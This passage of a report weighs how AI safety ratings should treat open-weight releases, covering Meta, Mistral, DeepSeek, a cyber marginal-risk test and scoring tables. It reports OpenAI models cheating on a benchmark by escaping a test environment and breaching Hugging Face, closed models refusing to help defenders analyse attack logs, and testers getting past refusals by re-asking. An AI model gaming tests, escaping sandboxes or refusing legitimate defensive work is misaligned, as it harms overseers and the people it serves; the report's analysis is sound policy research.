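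In August Zuckerberg returned to the case for openness with an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that he published it days after a Meta model had hacked another company. He treats open weights as protection against concentrated power, a different danger from those cited for closing models, so a developer can sincerely give safety as its reason for either choice. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested other motives, including regaining momentum after weaker models and winning political support against Chinese rivals.

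By October Meta was selling access to its closed Muse Wonder models. Prices ranged from 20 cents per million tokens for basic use to $200 a month for the premium version, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

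Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder, and safety and revenue could each explain the timing. The delay since April gave Meta time for more safety work, and Mint reports that the open model passed release criteria based on Meta's safety framework. The delay also meant that Meta gave away its second-best model only after it had a better one to sell. Revenue explains Meta's openness in 2024 well, and its closed models of 2026 support both motives. Meta's case is also evidence that the second diagram isn't a general rule, because Meta closed its best model even though safety was never part of its reason for existing.

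### Mistral and DeepSeek

Commercial interest explains why Mistral has both closed and opened the weights of its flagship model. When it launched the first Mistral Large in February 2024, it kept the weights closed and sold access through its own API and Microsoft's cloud. It later opened the weights of Large 4, which suited buyers who want to run models themselves. Mistral kept the 2024 weights closed despite its objection to a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

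Neither motive neatly explains DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that closed models give a company only a temporary lead, because rivals catch up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff's knowledge, and he saw open publication as a way to earn respect and attract talented people. His view on attracting talent is similar to Sutskever's 2016 point about recruitment.

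Liang could act on this view because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research. That fits Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that a company with income from elsewhere can give its models away. But DeepSeek also sells low-priced API access to models that anyone can download, so a developer can sell access without closing its weights. Customers may pay because running a large model themselves is difficult.

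### What stated motives can't prove

Developers choose which reasons to publish and when. OpenAI released its emails in response to Musk's lawsuit and had an interest in showing that he had agreed to less openness. Musk had the opposite interest when he filed his complaint. Wang explained the biology risk after journalists had begun asking why Meta had abandoned its open approach.

People inside a company can also describe the same decision differently. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* covers the September 2026 launch of Meta's Muse agent, which carries out tasks for its users. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting said that Zuckerberg, worried about a small competitor, had declared the agent ready despite the risks. A Meta spokesperson denied that the competitor had prompted the launch and said the company had delayed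 the agent for months to get it right. This case concerned a product launch, but accounts of why a company closed its weights could differ in the same way.

A company that fears misuse might still have closed its weights for revenue if the model had been harmless. Even a sincere explanation therefore doesn't show what the company would have done without that fear, and the causal diagrams depend on that unobserved choice.

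Releasing an old model's weights is weak evidence of why the developer first withheld them. A developer worried about misuse can release them once equally capable open models exist, and a developer protecting its sales can release them once customers have moved on to a better model. These conditions tend to occur at about the same time, as they did for Muse Spark.

Cases where the motives conflict are more informative. GPT-2 comes close to one, because OpenAI withheld a model that it wasn't selling. In the reverse case, a developer that closed a profitable model with little potential for misuse, such as one that only translates text, would probably be protecting its revenue.

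## Should releasing weights lower a developer's safety score?

Lowering a developer's safety score for releasing weights is a bias only if the release makes no difference to safety. If the release adds danger, removing every criterion that penalises it hides a real difference between developers.

The answer also depends on what the score is for. People deciding which companies to trust want to know how careful each one is, while people estimating future harm want to know how much danger each company's products add. A careful developer that publishes a strong model after thorough tests can add more danger than a careless one that publishes a weak model.

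### Release as a safety decision

One view is that a rating should count the release of a capable model's weights because it is itself a major safety decision. The main argument is that, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it launches a closed service. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes this argument about increasingly capable models.

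Toh and Jain also argue that a developer's pre-release test results don't carry over once other people fine-tune the model, merge it with other models or build agents around it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. A score for the original model is weak evidence of how safe such altered copies are.

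Neither argument supports penalizing every release equally. Toh and Jain want weak models for teaching to be as open as possible, and would rule out public downloads only for systems at or near the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute likewise warns about irreversible misuse of models with dangerous capabilities. CFG wants developers to open models in proportion to the safety they have demonstrated. A rater who takes this view therefore has to find out how capable the model was and how the developer tested it.

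CFG also contrasts two release decisions from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. If R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, Anthropic's caution achieved less than it appeared to, because people could download R1 instead. But CFG concedes that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the example doesn't establish that R1 was as dangerous.

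### Counting only the marginal risk

A second view is that release should lower a score only when it adds to the danger that people already face. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined this marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

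1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the weights adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought the debate was contentious partly because researchers had covered different steps of the test and made different assumptions. They didn't conclude that open models were safe, and they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

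The US government took a similar approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published in 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones.

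NTIA also described a problem with waiting for evidence that a certain kind of model is dangerous. That evidence may come only after someone has developed or released such a model, and if the weights are already public by then, the copies can't be recalled.

### The marginal-risk test applied to cyberattacks

Both documents concern models from 2024. Cyberattacks are a good area for repeating the test because the UK AI Security Institute measured the gap between open and closed models in July 2026.

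One threat is a person with some technical training who wants AI's help to break into company networks. Without a new open model, that person can try to get past a closed model's safeguards or use an older open model. Companies can defend themselves with ordinary security measures and AI tools that find flaws before attackers do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encourages organisations to use both.

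The fourth step needs evidence about what a release adds. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks.

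A rater could report a small or a substantial marginal risk from the same results, depending on the comparison model. Compared with the best closed models, GLM-5.2 added no new ability, but it made an ability that was a few months old available without enforceable safeguards. Compared with V4-Pro, released about two months earlier, it was modestly better on the short tasks and showed a larger improvement on the simulated attacks.

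Low prices and weak safeguards add to the risk. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

The institute describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The lag was longer in 2025. CFG cites a 2024 estimate of five to 22 months by the research group Epoch AI, though Epoch covered a wider range of tasks.

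The last step is to state the uncertainties. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. Its results cover only cyber skills and don't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

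The marginal-risk test supports some penalty for releasing a leading open model with strong cyber skills, and little or none for releasing a weaker one. It measures added danger better than it measures a developer's care. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open model the institute had tested, would lose more points than a developer whose open model was much less capable, however carelessly that developer had behaved.

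Small increases can also add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they studied gpt-oss. If ten successive open models were each 5% more capable than the last, the tenth would be about 63% more capable than the model that preceded the series. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review this cumulative trend periodically.

### Openness as a safety benefit

Supporters of open release argue that it can make AI safer. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models reason and fail, and the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team uses open models for part of its research. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents other scientists from repeating earlier experiments.

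*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts in San Francisco in November 2024. The group concluded that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, protections built by many organisations, and oversight from a wider range of cultures. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google published for examining the inner workings of its open Gemma 2 models. They also acknowledged large gaps, including weak defences against prompt injection and too few safety tests in languages other than English.

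Several participants worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, such as Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, so the group was not neutral. Gemma Scope suggests that a company can provide some of the research benefit without publishing its strongest model, because Google kept its Gemini models closed.

Another argument for publishing weights is that it makes power less concentrated. When a few companies control the best models, they alone decide what those models will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues note that an open model lets other developers set different limits. It also reduces the chance that one flaw will affect thousands of products built on the same closed model, though Tse and colleagues warn that a popular open model can spread flaws in the same way. Less concentrated power may be a good reason to publish weights, but we can learn little from it about how carefully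 a developer tests for dangerous abilities.

Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. OpenAI's models, trying to cheat on a benchmark, escaped a test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Axios reports that commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face because of their security restrictions, so the company used open models on its own computers.

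The breach shows that closed weights don't guarantee safety, and the response to it shows that refusals can hinder defenders. But a closed developer could address the refusal problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model. The case is therefore stronger evidence for giving defenders reliable access than for publishing weights.

A rater who accepts the benefit argument still has to decide who earns the credit. Outside researchers do much of the work, and Kapoor and colleagues stress that releasing weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it. They add that some research also needs the training data. Crediting developers for what they contribute, such as documentation, data and intermediate checkpoints, would be fairer than giving an automatic bonus for releasing weights.

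### The open letter of July 2026

Companies made the case for openness to US policymakers in an open letter dated 24 July 2026. An early copy, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, lists 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

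The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to fund shared data, testing tools and computing.

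When the letter appeared, US lawmakers had just proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. No developer could build a reliable kill switch into copies that other people control. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter, and interprets it as an attempt to counter any US ban or limit.

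Many signatories would also profit from open models. NVIDIA sells chips that every additional model needs. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued that open models in customers' own data centres would help control costs. Hugging Face distributes open models and Mistral sells services built on them. Anthropic's absence also fits its interests, since it sells access to closed models and, as Axios notes, was preparing to go public.

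Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to interpret, because both companies earn money from closed models. But signing required little of them, since the letter didn't commit any company to publishing its strongest model. For a safety rating, a signature is evidence of a company's policy position but provides almost no information about its precautions.

### A framework written for open weights

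The letter contains no standard for deciding which models are safe to release. Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed one later in 2026 in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It accompanies a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and adapts the parts that assume a developer can monitor users or withdraw a model. It covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier.

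Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge a release by four factors: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what someone could make it do after altering it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone deliberately removes the safeguards.
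- **Yellow:** release in stages or only to vetted users, or offer an API while evaluating whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** suspend the release.

The amount of testing a model needs depends on how capable it is relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at the same level needs standard tests, and one well below needs only simplified tests. Developers should retest the affected parts after any important change, including a change in how the model is released.

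A rater could turn this advice into questions that an open developer is able to pass:

- Did the developer test a deliberately altered copy?
- Did it compare the model with existing open and closed ones?
- Did it say in advance which result would stop the release?
- Did it explain why it chose full release over a staged or restricted one?
- Did it publish enough documentation for outsiders to check its claims?

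OpenAI's release of gpt-oss would pass the first two. It would only partly pass the third, because OpenAI had published its definition of the "High" danger level but not which biology test results would count as reaching it.

The framework isn't ready to serve as a scoring standard by itself. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment and give no numbers for combining the four factors, so two raters could put the same model in different zones. The framework also doesn't define "well below" the frontier, so GLM-5.2, which is four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, could need either standard or simplified tests. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that a model escapes human control, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

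Z.ai's role is also a problem, because the company would be helping to write the standard it is graded on. Its staged release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of good practice. A rater could reduce the conflict by borrowing the framework's questions and having independent experts set the pass marks. Closed developers could answer matching questions from the general framework, which has the same six stages and danger lines.

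### Four ways to score Anthropic and Z.ai

In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic had the highest score among developers with closed flagships, and Z.ai had the highest among those with open flagships. The table shows their scores under four methods. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators, so the second and third methods leave out the whole Current Harms domain, where release mode matters most.

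| Method | Anthropic (closed) | Z.ai (open) | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One absolute score | 2.66 | 0.88 | How much of the gap comes from the release |
| "Not applicable" for items that open release makes impossible | 2.59 to 2.65 | 0.66 to 0.72 | The danger from copies without those protections |
| Separate scores for release and conduct | Conduct 2.59 to 2.65; weights withheld | Conduct 0.66 to 0.72; weights released with no published test of an altered copy | How the two should combine |
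| Rank among developers with the same release mode | 1st of 6 | 1st of 3 | The size of the gap between the groups |

An absolute score is easy to compare and suits readers who want to know the total danger. But a low score could mean a dangerous release, poor testing or both, and each would call for a different response from the company.

Marking items "not applicable" for open developers can reward them for giving up control. In a scheme with ten equally weighted items, three of which require control of the service, a closed developer that passes one of those three and six of the other seven scores 70%. If it publishes its weights and the rater excuses it from the three items, its score rises to 86% (six out of seven), although it has only lost a protection. The method also works badly with the index's broad domains, since dropping Current Harms removes Z.ai's best grade.

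Ranking developers within groups makes Z.ai look like Anthropic's equal, although its score is a third as high. A developer's rank also depends on who else is in its group. Z.ai had only two rivals with open flagships, and Meta would have been in that group before it closed its flagship in April.

Scoring the release decision separately from a developer's other safety practices loses the least information. A rater can judge the release by its marginal risk and the tests the developer ran beforehand, and judge governance, testing and disclosure by the same standards for every developer. Each model should get its own release score, because withholding the latest Claude prevents much more misuse than withholding the first one. However, few developers publish tests of altered copies of their models, so raters would lack evidence for many release scores.

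A single ranking still requires combining the two scores. The next table adds the release decision as a seventh domain, weighted equally with the other six, and shows the results for the two extreme grades, an A (4.0) and an F (0). For example, Anthropic's six existing domain scores total 15.96, so an A gives it (15.96 + 4) ÷ 7 = 2.85. Some double counting remains because Current Harms already includes release-dependent indicators. The table includes Alibaba because its flagship was closed and its overall score was almost the same as Z.ai's.

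| Treatment of the release decision | Anthropic (closed) | Z.ai (open) | Alibaba (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored separately | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| A for withholding, F for releasing | 2.85 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| A for releasing, F for withholding | 2.28 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

Anthropic stays ahead of Z.ai by at least 0.95 points even when open weights earn full marks and closed weights earn none, but the order of Z.ai and Alibaba depends entirely on how the rater views releasing weights. A flat penalty would also create an odd incentive, because under the second row's rule Z.ai could gain 0.57 points by keeping its next flagship model closed, without running any more safety tests.
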